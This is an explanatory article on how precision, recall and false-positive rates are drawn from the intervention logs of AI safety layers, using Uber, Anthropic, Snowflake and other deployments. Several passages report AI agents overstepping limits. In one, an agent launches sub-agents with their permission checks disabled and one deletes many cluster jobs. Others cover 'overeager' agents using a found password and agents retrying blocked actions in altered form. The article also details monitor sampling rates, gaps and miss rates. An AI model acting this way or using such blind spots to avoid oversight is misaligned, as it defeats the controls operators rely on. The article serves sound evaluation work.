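# Precision, recall and false-positive rates from the intervention logs of deployed AI safety layers

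## What an intervention log records and what the three rates mean

A safety layer checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system is in use. It can be a set of rules, a second AI model or a classifier, which is a program that sorts cases into categories, here usually "allow" and "block". The layer can block a case, pause it until a person approves it, or flag it for someone to read later. Each block, pause or flag is an intervention, and the intervention log is the stored record of these interventions, with any context the operator kept.

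Developers use these logs to make claims about how well a layer works, such as "96 percent of interventions were true positives". This means that 96 of every 100 blocks, pauses and flags were applied to something that was actually harmful or forbidden. Verifying the claim would require the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each case, independent of what the layer decided. Nobody has a record of that, so developers use reference labels instead, which are judgements about the logged cases made by a person, a panel or another model.

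Safety layers differ in what they check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions classifiers that run over the inputs and outputs of the company's released Claude models. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that the ride-hailing company Uber runs around its customer-facing agents, which are AI systems that can call tools and services to complete tasks. Uber's layer checks the user's request when it arrives and the agent's answer before it goes out, but not the steps the agent takes in between. For each check, a language model reads a written description of what that agent may and may not do, and returns one word, "allow" or "block". Because the user is waiting, Uber wants nine in ten of these calls to finish within 100 milliseconds.

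### What a log entry holds

The table shows an invented entry from a layer around a coding agent.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 June, 14:02:11 |
| Input or action | Command to delete a customer database |
| Verdict | Block |
| Score | 0.91 (the layer blocks at 0.80 and above) |
| Policy version | 12 |
| Outcome | Command did not run; agent asked the user for instructions |

The score is the layer's measure of how strongly the case resembles something forbidden, and the operator chooses the threshold score at which the layer blocks. The policy version matters because rules change. Version 11 may have allowed the same command, and if it did, a percentage that pools blocks from both versions doesn't accurately describe either one. None of the six fields records whether the block was right.

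Uber's records are similar. For every interaction, allowed or blocked, the system stores the decision, the agent's identifier, the boundary it evaluated, the policy version, how long the check took and the final outcome. The routine metrics leave out the text of requests and answers. Uber keeps that text only for a sample, redacts or trims it, restricts access to it and deletes it after a set period. This is sensible for privacy, but someone reviewing a block a year later may have the decision and policy version without the text needed to judge whether the block was justified.

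A logged refusal is not always a judgement about harm. Uber's system rejects any prompt above a certain length before it reaches the model, and Pal and colleagues report that these rejections make up 2.1 percent of production traffic. Uber monitors them as a separate operational figure. An operator that counted them as safety blocks would inflate its block rate with rejections unrelated to safety.

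### The four counts and the rates

Every case that passes through a safety layer belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether it was harmful or forbidden and whether the layer intervened:

- A true positive (TP) is a harmful case on which the layer intervened.
- A false positive (FP) is a harmless case on which the layer intervened.
- A false negative (FN) is a harmful case that the layer let through.
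- A true negative (TN) is a harmless case that the layer let through.

A positive is an intervention by the layer, and a true positive usually means that the user or the agent tried to do something harmful. "Harmful" is shorthand for anything the layer is supposed to block. Uber's layer can also block harmless requests that fall outside an agent's job, such as a medical question to a ride-booking assistant. If the agent's owner has forbidden such requests, blocking one is a true positive.

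Four ratios follow from the counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of interventions that were right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful cases on which the layer intervened.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases on which the layer intervened.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all cases that were harmful.

The first three measure the layer. Prevalence describes the traffic, though precision depends on it as well.

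Suppose an agent attempts 100,000 actions, of which 200 are dangerous. The layer blocks 150 of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 100 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 150 (TP) | 100 (FP) | 250 |
| Allowed | 50 (FN) | 99,700 (TN) | 99,750 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Precision is 150 out of 250, or 60 percent. Recall is 150 out of 200, or 75 percent. The false-positive rate is 100 out of 99,800, or about 0.1 percent. Prevalence is 0.2 percent.

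Of the 250 blocks, 100 were mistakes, which is 40 percent. This figure is one minus precision, and statisticians call it the false discovery rate, but people often call it the "false-positive rate" as well. Dividing the same 100 wrong blocks by the number of harmless actions gives 0.1 percent, which is 400 times smaller. Both figures are correct, and a developer could publish either as the false-positive rate, so the published rate means little unless the reader knows what the developer divided by.

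Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is a poor substitute for any of the three rates. In the example it is 99.85 percent, but a layer that never blocked anything would score 99.8 percent on the same traffic.

An operator can usually raise precision by accepting lower recall. Suppose the operator of the example layer adds a second check, which withdraws 90 of the 100 mistaken blocks but also 80 of the 150 correct ones. Precision rises from 60 to 87.5 percent (70 out of 80), but recall falls from 75 to 35 percent. Anyone who sees only the precision figure will think the layer has improved. Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off in the monitors that scan its own staff's use of AI. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, a second filtering stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but in two cases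 also discarded most of the true positives. That may well be reasonable when reviewers can read only about 50 agent runs a week, but high precision among those 50 would not show how many true positives the filter had discarded.

Pal and colleagues tested several versions of Uber's layer on a benchmark of 2,180 messages whose correct answers they had fixed in advance. Of these, 2,000 are either plainly legitimate or plainly forbidden, in roughly equal numbers. On these 2,000, the best version had a precision of 96.3 percent and a recall of 95.3 percent, and it wrongly blocked 3.6 percent of the legitimate messages. These rates correspond to about 950 true positives, 47 false negatives, 36 false positives and 970 true negatives. Pal and colleagues call the false-positive rate the "false-blocked rate" and call one minus recall, or FN / (FN + TP), the "false-approved rate".

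The other 180 messages combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one, such as a valid booking followed by an instruction to send data to a stranger. The layer blocked 92.2 percent of them. If these messages count as forbidden, those blocks are true positives, and over the whole benchmark precision is 96.9 percent and the false-blocked rate is 3.6 percent. If they count as legitimate because part of each one is, the same blocks are false positives, precision falls to 82.5 percent and the false-blocked rate rises to 17.1 percent. The layer's verdicts are the same in both calculations. Only the definition of "forbidden" changes, and somebody has to choose it, since the right definition can't be determined from the layer's performance.

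### Which counts a log can supply

Unlike a benchmark, an intervention log doesn't include labels showing which actions should have been blocked. In the 100,000-action example, the log holds 250 entries. If the operator also counts traffic, it knows that the other 99,750 actions went through, so it can report a block rate of 0.25 percent. To find out that 150 of the blocks were correct and 100 were mistakes, someone has to examine and label the entries. The operator can then calculate precision, which is only as accurate as the labels.

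Labelling the interventions is not enough to calculate recall, because an intervention log has no entries for the 50 dangerous actions that the layer let through. Some systems, such as Uber's, record every interaction, but in their logs those 50 would be among the 99,750 lines marked "allow", with nothing to distinguish them. Estimating how many dangerous actions the layer missed takes separate work on the allowed traffic.

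The 96 percent claim is compatible with both high and low recall, because the log is the same however many dangerous actions the layer missed. Suppose reviewers find that 240 of the 250 blocks were correct, so precision is 96 percent. If the layer missed 10 dangerous actions, its recall is also 96 percent (240 out of 250), but if it missed 4,760, its recall is 4.8 percent (240 out of 5,000).

The false-positive rate is easier to estimate than recall, even though its formula includes the true negatives. When harmful cases are rare, nearly all traffic is harmless, so the total number of cases approximates the number of harmless ones. The 10 mistaken blocks are 0.0100 percent of harmless actions if the layer missed 10 dangerous ones, and 0.0105 percent if it missed 4,760. An operator with labelled interventions and a count of total traffic can therefore estimate the false-positive rate fairly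 reliably without knowing the layer's recall.

Operators also have numbers that need no labelling, such as the block rate and the results of shadow mode, in which a safety layer runs on live traffic and the operator records its verdicts without acting on them. Uber tries out new policies this way and compares their verdicts with those of the policy in force. Pal and colleagues write that allow and block rates, and disagreements between shadow and active policies, "are not themselves estimates of false-positive or false-negative rates". These numbers help operators find cases worth investigating, but they say that estimating error rates requires examples with known labels or samples that someone has judged independently.

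If the block rate doubles overnight, the layer may have started blocking too much, or an attack may be under way. When two policies disagree about a case, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. When both allow a dangerous request, no disagreement is recorded, so two policies that miss the same requests will look excellent by this measure. Pal and colleagues warn in particular against treating agreement with the active policy as ground truth. Before they include an unlabelled production case in their reported metrics, a stronger model judges it without seeing the layer's decision, and independent reviewers then settle the cases where the model and the layer disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree.

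### Traffic that never reaches the log

An intervention log can have large gaps, as a case in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Anthropic runs blocking classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not protect the platforms where outside contractors converse with the models and rate them to produce training feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags.

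Two other readings of the risk report match the press account on the main points. thezvi gives the same number of people and exchanges and the same "internal use" setting. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also agrees on the dates and the loss of the flag log. The accounts are less clear on whether the classifiers never ran or ran and had their results discarded, but in either case no log entry exists.

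A gap like this does not show up in precision. The contractor traffic added no interventions, right or wrong, so the 133 million exchanges would not have changed a precision figure that Anthropic computed from its flags for those eleven months. In the log, traffic that nobody checked looks the same as traffic in which the classifiers found nothing. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and according to The Next Web, it did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its February rating for the relevant risk from "very low" to "low".

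Anthropic had kept the conversations themselves, which partly made up for the problem. It ran Claude Sonnet 5, one of its models, over every message that a human had sent in the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts picked at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate ends. This is decent evidence that nothing dramatic happened, but the search relied on a second classifier, and staff would not have read any harmful conversation that it missed.

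Smaller gaps in the logs are common. Anthropic's monitors of internal AI use only sample much of the traffic. According to ai.rud.is and thezvi, one monitor covers 25 percent of potentially impactful tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and a nominal 0.02 percent of everything else. If the sampling is random, one flag in the first group represents about four cases, and one flag in the second represents about 500. Adding up the raw flags would badly misrepresent where problems occur.

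Some AI use is not monitored at all. In a case described in the same risk report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of it from the missing jobs. The company thinks the deletion was accidental and that the agent meant to remove only its own jobs. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic cannot confirm this because there is no record.

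Even a stored record is useful only if someone searches the right part of it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents from cybersecurity tests after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, it had used an AI-driven search to find those transcripts, and the search missed some. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for the evaluation organisation METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

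## How logged interventions become a precision figure

To turn an intervention log into a precision figure, an operator first chooses a period and a policy version and decides whether to count actions, sessions or accounts. The operator then merges repeated entries, removes test traffic and selects cases for review. After reviewers label the cases, the operator decides how to treat unclear ones and divides the number judged correct by the total. Most of these steps can reasonably be done in more than one way, and the choices can produce very different figures for the same layer.

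An invented log shows how much the precision figure can change. In June, version 12 of a coding agent's safety layer blocked 1,000 actions. Reviewers read all of them, judged 940 blocks right and 40 wrong, and could not decide about the other 20. The operator counted those 20 as right and reported that 96 percent of interventions were true positives.

The example is hypothetical because no operator appears to have published a production precision near 96 percent along with its counts. Uber's 96.3 percent comes from a benchmark. For live traffic, Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1 percent and a false-allow rate below 2 percent, but they give no counts, and those two rates alone don't determine precision.

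### Period, policy version and unit

Suppose version 11 of the invented layer blocked another 1,000 actions in May, and 800 of those blocks were right. Over both months, 1,760 of 2,000 blocks were right, or 88 percent. The June figure measures how well the current rules work, while this pooled figure reflects what users experienced over the two months.

Changing the policy can change precision even when the model and the traffic stay the same. Pal and colleagues ran the same benchmark messages through the same model with different policies. Precision was 85.4 percent with only a list of forbidden requests, 96.3 percent with a refined list of permitted ones, and 92.2 percent with both kinds of list. In production, Uber's system copies a policy's lists into a fixed snapshot when the policy goes live, and staff make later changes in a separate copy. Otherwise, two log entries with the same version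 number could come from different rules.

The operator also has to decide what to count. Snowflake, a cloud data company, tested a detector that reads the whole sequence of an agent's steps, which the company calls a trajectory. The trial covered about 12,000 trajectories from its engineering staff, and Snowflake counted the results by user. The detector flagged three users. Further analysis confirmed one case, in which an agent had terminated a process for everyone in a cloud workspace. The other two users were doing software development that looked like network mapping, so precision by user is one in three. Snowflake doesn't say how many trajectories the detector flagged for each user, but if there were ten for the user in the confirmed case and one for each of the others, precision by trajectory would be 83 percent (10 of 12).

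The number of blocks in a log depends on what counts as a single action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that allows or blocks actions by the company's coding agent and treats commands chained on one line as one action. A layer that checked each command separately could log several blocks for the same line.

### Repeats and test traffic

Retries after a block can fill a log with copies of one event. When the auto mode classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, not to work around the block. The agent may then do something harmless, or it may retry the forbidden action in a slightly different form, and each refused retry is logged as another block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user to step in, or ends the process if there is no user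 to ask. One bad plan can therefore produce as many as 20 blocks in a session.

Correct and mistaken blocks may not repeat equally often. Anthropic writes that a mistaken block leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another path. If an agent with a forbidden goal keeps trying until it reaches the limit, the log will contain more repeats of correct blocks than of mistaken ones. Precision calculated per log entry will then overstate how often the layer is right about a new situation.

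Half of the blocks in the invented log come from an agent of this kind. A scheduled job with a faulty instruction ran on 25 nights in June, and each night it made 20 attempts to delete a production table, with permitted commands in between. The other 500 blocks came from 500 different sessions. If the operator counts sessions instead of blocks, precision falls from 96 to 92.4 percent (485 of 525). If the operator treats the whole job as one event, since one faulty instruction caused every attempt, precision is 92.0 percent (461 of 501).

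Merging repeated alerts into one case raises precision when their shared verdict is wrong. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviewed about 73,000 alerts that AI tools and agents had set off in the security systems of companies served by Intezer, a security vendor. One detection at one customer produced 55 percent of all alerts with a "critical" verdict. It treated a Windows program as a sign that an intruder was copying tools between machines, when a developer's coding agent was setting up its working environment. If every one of those alerts had that harmless cause, precision among the critical alerts could not exceed 45 percent, even if all the others were correct. If they were merged into one case, the mistake would barely affect the figure.

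An operator therefore needs a written rule for merging related interventions. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses a simple rule that counts repeated alerts about the same situation as a single detection. This is harder to apply to agents, because an agent can pursue one goal through commands that look nothing alike. When Pal and colleagues divide examples between tuning and validation, they keep near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign together, and they limit how many examples any one source can contribute. Related cases also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The unmerged count is still useful because it shows how often the layer interrupted someone.

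Test traffic is another source of easy true positives, because security staff attack their own company's systems on purpose and a working safety layer will detect it. Over three weeks, Snowflake ran its detector on about 6,000 sessions from authorised testers. The detector first flagged risky activity by every tester, but issued no alerts once it took account of their permissions. Whether the initial flags count as true or false positives depends on whether the detector is meant to find all attacks or only unauthorised ones. Excluding test traffic avoids this question and gives a figure for ordinary use, which is usually what readers want.

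In the invented log, 300 of the correct blocks came from the operator's own red team. If we exclude those and count the nightly job once, precision is 80.1 percent (161 of 201).

Test entries can also get into a log by accident. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitoring tool whose automated tests wrote invented failures into its production history about three times a day for around two months. Wu found these entries only when pulling the data to decide whether to put the tool into full use.

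### Selecting and labelling cases

The operator of the invented layer reviewed every block, which is rarely practical on a busy system. A random sample of blocks gives an unbiased estimate of precision. Operators often have good reasons to review doubtful cases first, but then they have to weight the results.

Uber, for example, reviews the cases where a second model disagrees, plus a sample of those where it agrees. Suppose the second model agrees with 900 of 1,000 blocks. Reviewers read all 100 disagreements and find 40 of the blocks right. They also read a random 100 of the agreements and find 98 right. Each agreement in the sample stands for nine blocks, so the 98 count as 882, and the estimated precision for the whole log is 922 out of 1,000, or 92.2 percent. Without this weighting, the figure would be 138 out of 200, or 69 percent.

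Selection also affects what may be the closest thing to a real production figure of 96 percent. *Owner-Harm* (2026) reports a trial in which a new safety layer ran in shadow mode beside an existing rule-based one, over 30,204 calls. The new layer flagged 161 calls that the old one allowed. The paper counts 157 of these as true positives, based on a sample reviewed by the layer's own developer, and four as mistakes. That gives 97.5 percent, but this isn't the layer's precision, because it leaves out any calls that both systems flagged.

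Reviewers then need to define a correct alert, and changing that definition can affect the precision figure more than all the earlier steps together. Fishbein sorted the 73,000 alerts into real attacks (0.02 percent), genuine risks (5.8 percent) and noise (94.1 percent). The risks were mostly legitimate work done unsafely, such as a developer running a coding agent with its permission prompts switched off. About 15 alerts were correct if only attacks count as true positives, and over 4,000 were correct if risks count too. A team hunting for intruders would reasonably count only attacks, while a team trying to reduce its exposure would also count risks. Most of the noise came from detection rules that predate AI agents, so neither definition gives a fair estimate of precision for a layer designed for agents.

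### Unclear cases

Some cases stay unresolved after review, and the operator has to count them as right, count them as wrong or leave them out. Snowflake has published enough detail about one review to compare these options. Reviewers examined 610 of the sessions that its detector flagged in a fixed set of internal company data, checking each one's original request, agent actions, evidence of authorisation and outcome. They confirmed 21 detections, listed two more as candidates, marked 26 as needing more context, and found that 561 were authorised engineering or security work.

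| Treatment of the 28 unresolved sessions | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All count as wrong | 21 / 610 | 3.4 percent |
| All left out | 21 / 582 | 3.6 percent |
| Only the two candidates count as right | 23 / 610 | 3.8 percent |
| All count as right | 49 / 610 | 8.0 percent |

The counts are Snowflake's own, and it doesn't publish any of these percentages. It says the results don't measure production accuracy, because the detector selected the sessions, the reviewers applied a conservative standard, and 26 cases remained open. Still, more than nine in ten flags fell on legitimate work however the cases are counted, even though the most generous count gives more than double the precision of the strictest. Much of that work, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, resembled an attack in its mechanics. Snowflake concludes that neither the mechanics of an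 action nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context.

The effect of leaving out unclear cases depends on how accurate the layer is. Let *p* be the precision among resolved cases and *u* the share of all cases that reviewers could not resolve. The precision over all cases then lies between *p*(1 − *u*), if every unresolved intervention was wrong, and *p*(1 − *u*) + *u*, if every one was right. In Snowflake's review, *u* is 4.6 percent and *p* is 3.6 percent, which is close to the bottom of the range from 3.4 to 8.0 percent. With the same *u*, a layer with a *p* of 96 percent would have a range from 91.6 to 96.2 percent, so a developer who published the 96 percent figure would be reporting nearly the best possible result.

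The 201 blocks that remain in the invented log still include the 20 undecided ones. Precision is 80.1 percent if the operator counts these as right, 77.9 percent if it leaves them out (141 of 181), and 70.1 percent if it counts them as wrong (141 of 201). The operator's first figure was 96 percent, and the layer's verdicts and the reviewers' judgements have not changed since then.

### Fixing the rules before reading the data

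An operator who makes these choices after seeing the labels will be tempted to pick the ones that give the highest precision, and can do so without being dishonest at any single step. One remedy is to pre-register the analysis by writing down the rules before looking at the data, as many experimental scientists do.

Wu, an independent researcher, did this for the monitoring tool whose tests had polluted its log. The tool reads the daily output of Wu's own AI agent system and flags text in which the system has turned an internal error into fluent but false content. The system had earlier written an analysis of a "platform crisis" based only on error pages. The tool's flags lower quality scores and alert a person in enforcing mode, but not in shadow mode.

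Before reading the shadow-mode data, Wu set three conditions for switching to enforcing mode. The tool must have no unfixed fault that would keep producing false positives, must have either a confirmed true positive or a period without flags, and must cost almost nothing to run on quiet days. The rules for the analysis specify which log field assigns an entry to shadow or enforcing mode and which contaminated entries to drop. One person labels each flag on the day it appears and leaves undecided cases out of the denominator. Wu also promised to report a period without flags as an absence of evidence, not a success.

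The enforcing period was supposed to last 14 days, from 26 July to 8 August 2026. Wu excluded the first day because its entry lacked the field that identifies the mode, and has no data for the last because the computer was off. In the remaining 12 days the tool flagged nothing. With no true positives and no false positives, precision is zero divided by zero, which Wu reports as undefined. Without that rule, someone could easily have claimed 100 percent precision because no flag was wrong.

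The choice of period mattered here too. The tool's one known false positive in shadow mode came on 29 June, the day before the registered shadow period began, when a rule against repeated filler text flagged star ratings. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the tool then flagged nothing for 26 days. If the shadow period had started one day earlier, its only flag would have been this false positive, and precision would have been 0 percent instead of undefined.

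Wu writes in the abstract that the pre-registered analysis rules were frozen before the enforcing period opened, but later in the paper dates the freeze to 31 July, five days after the period began. Wu writes that no one had read the period's data by then, which readers have to take on trust. Wu also built the tool and would have been judging its flags.

Precision is undefined when a tool flags nothing, which can happen because there were no failures to catch or because the tool could not catch them. In offline tests, the tool's fixed rules caught all six known failures but none of four new kinds. By 5 October the log held another 56 entries from enforcing mode, and the tool had again flagged none. Wu did not add them to the results because the study's rules require a new end date to be set before anyone reads the data.

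### Percentages without counts

Wu published the counts and declined to give a percentage. Companies more often publish a percentage without the counts, which they may treat as confidential. In *SIRF*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a model that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu uses to check an older system's decisions to restrict or freeze accounts.

The main test set in Wu and colleagues' offline tests has 1,000 accounts, of which 596 are risky, 250 borderline and 154 harmless. They set the model's threshold so that at least 95 percent of the accounts it flags as risky are risky, and then measure how many of the risky accounts it finds. It finds 71.3 percent, or about 425, so it wrongly flags at most 22 others. Borderline accounts have their own label, so flagging one as risky counts as a mistake, which is stricter than leaving unclear cases out.

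In this test, the developers chose a threshold to give the precision they wanted, then measured recall at that threshold. They chose the threshold on the same 1,000 accounts they used for the test, which they acknowledge is optimistic. On a second set of 4,638 accounts, the same threshold gave a precision of 95.7 percent, but that set contains roughly equal numbers from each category of account, so its mix differs from the one in production.

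Wu and colleagues withhold absolute volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals for the live system, citing compliance, and report relative changes instead. They say this part of the paper is meant to show that the system works in production, not to measure the size of its effect. In the account-freezing system, wrongful penalties fell by about 70 percent. A randomised comparison supports the direction of this change, since users were more active in the group where the new model could release accounts.

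A relative reduction in wrongful freezes does not determine precision. Suppose the old system froze 1,000 accounts, and the new model releases 70 percent of the wrongly frozen ones and keeps the rest frozen. If 100 of the original freezes were mistakes, 30 mistakes remain among 930 freezes, and precision is 96.8 percent. If 500 were mistakes, 150 remain among 650, and precision is 76.9 percent.

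## Why a low false-positive rate does not mean high precision

A developer may publish a false-positive rate instead of a precision figure, but a layer with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong in most of its blocks. If a layer blocks only 0.4 percent of harmless actions, and harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by a thousand to one, it blocks four harmless actions for every dangerous one that occurs. Most of its blocks are then wrong even if it catches every dangerous action. Converting a false-positive rate into precision requires the prevalence of dangerous actions, which an intervention log doesn't contain.

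### From error rates to precision

Suppose *N* cases pass through a layer with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, and a share *p* of them is harmful. There are *pN* harmful cases, and the layer correctly blocks *rpN* of them. There are (1 − *p*)*N* harmless cases, and it mistakenly blocks *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. When we divide the correct blocks by all blocks, *N* cancels:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

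The layer in the earlier 100,000-action example had a recall of 75 percent, a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent and a prevalence of 0.2 percent. The formula gives a precision of 0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.0010), or 60 percent, which matches the counts.

The same relation is easier to use as a ratio of correct blocks to mistaken ones:

correct blocks per mistaken block = (*r* / *f*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

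The first factor, *r* / *f*, is how many times more likely the layer is to block a harmful case than a harmless one. The second is the number of harmful cases per harmless case in the traffic. A precision of 96 percent means 24 correct blocks for each mistaken one. A layer can reach that precision by being very selective or by working on traffic with many harmful cases.

Benchmarks usually contain a large share of harmful messages. Uber's layer reached its 96.3 percent precision on a set in which about half the messages were forbidden. If only 1 in 100 were forbidden, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 21 percent. Precision would be about 50 percent with that 1-in-100 mix and the upper limits on errors that Uber reports for live traffic (1 percent of legitimate messages blocked, 2 percent of forbidden ones allowed).

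### The published error rates of Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic published error rates for the auto mode classifier in March 2026. The coding agent can always use read-only tools without being checked by the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project directory unchecked, because the user can review those edits through version control. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

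The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a language model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a one-word verdict. If it flags the action, the model reads the same input again and reasons before it decides. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision to approve an action.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

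| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6 percent | 17 percent |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8 percent | 5.7 percent |

An agent is overeager when it tries to help but goes further than the user authorised, for instance by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic calls the 17 percent false-negative rate for these actions "the honest number", so the calculation below uses a recall of 83 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent. The table applies these rates to a million actions.

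| Prevalence | Dangerous actions | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 83,000 | 3,600 | 96 percent |

Anthropic publishes neither a precision nor a prevalence for auto mode, so these precisions are arithmetic rather than Anthropic's own figures. The same two error rates are compatible with almost any precision, depending on how common dangerous actions are. Precision reaches 96 percent only if about 1 action in 10 is dangerous, and few people would keep using an agent that attempted something dangerous that often. Anthropic says its second test set is small because each case requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. This suggests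 that such actions are far rarer than 1 in 10.

A layer with low precision can still be good. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, more than four in five blocks would be mistakes, but they would affect only 1 in 250 harmless actions. The false-positive rate is the better measure of how much the layer disrupts harmless work. Precision matters more to someone who has to read the log or wants to cite the number of blocks as evidence of harm prevented.

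When harm is rare, improving recall does little for precision. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, catching every dangerous action would raise precision from 17 to 20 percent. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to 29 percent. To reach 96 percent at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0035 percent, or one mistaken block in roughly 29,000 harmless actions.

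The second stage is meant to reduce mistaken blocks. If 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would have a precision of about 1 percent. Adding the second stage would raise precision to 17 percent but lower recall from 93 to 83 percent. About 1 in 92 of the actions that reach the second stage would be dangerous, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall. The first stage passes on 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the second stage blocks 0.4 percent of all harmless actions, or about 4.7 percent of the harmless actions it checks. A developer could report either 0.4 or 4.7 percent as the second stage's false-positive rate, depending on whether the denominator is all the harmless actions in the test or only those the second stage checks.

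OpenAI also filters actions before review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies only those actions by the company's coding agent, Codex, that cross a set boundary. OpenAI says the reviewer approves around 99 percent of them. Because most actions never reach the reviewer, actions that should be blocked are probably more common among those it sees than in Codex's work as a whole. That should raise precision, but we can't tell from a block rate of about 1 percent how many of the blocks are right.

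### Rates from different test sets

The calculation above takes its recall from the 52 overeager actions and its false-positive rate from the 10,000 tool calls. It is valid only if the overeager actions resemble the dangerous actions in ordinary use and the tool calls resemble the harmless ones.

The first condition may not hold. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. If the classifier tends to miss the same things that people miss, its recall in ordinary use is lower than 83 percent. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage and compare designs, which tends to make test results better than performance on new cases. The 17 percent miss rate is also imprecise, even for actions of this kind, because it is based on only nine missed actions.

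Anthropic describes the 10,000 tool calls as actual calls from its employees but doesn't say how it established that they were benign. If nobody checked, some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct. It also doesn't say whether the calls include the reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the false-positive rate among actions the classifier checks is higher than 0.4 percent. Anyone using the formula needs to know which set of actions the two error rates cover, because prevalence has to refer to the same set.

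Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most paid plans, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports more recall figures. In one test, a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission prompt in each of 1,053 coding sessions, and the classifier blocked 89 percent of these commands. In another, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12 percent of the attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that the 7 percent "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

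The announcement gives no new false-positive rate. Changes that make a classifier catch more attacks can also make it block more harmless actions. Combining the newer recall figures with the 0.4 percent false-positive rate from March would therefore mix two versions of the classifier and two kinds of traffic.

It doesn't report the prevalence of dangerous actions either, though two of its figures could be mistaken for that. Users reject 3 percent of permission prompts, but they often approve by reflex, so this doesn't measure how many actions are dangerous. Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Because this figure covers only flagged sessions and counts sessions rather than actions, the share of dangerous actions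 in all traffic could be far smaller.

### An independent stress test

An outside group has measured both error rates on a single set of actions and found much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code in auto mode carry out routine maintenance tasks with ambiguous instructions: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files.

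Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts, 32 for each kind of task, and varied how specific the instruction was, how many items it could cover and whether it targeted a low-risk or high-risk environment. In one prompt, the user names the exact job to cancel, while in another the user only mentions that a stale job "could use attention". For each prompt, a fixed rule based on the ticket number, owner and environment determines which items the user has authorised the agent to touch, and all others are off limits. The items are similar, so the name of a job the agent may cancel can differ by one letter from the name of a job it must leave alone.

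The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, compared each one with the fixed rule. Ji and colleagues counted 27 true positives, 89 true negatives, 22 false positives and 115 false negatives. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81.0 percent) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8 percent).

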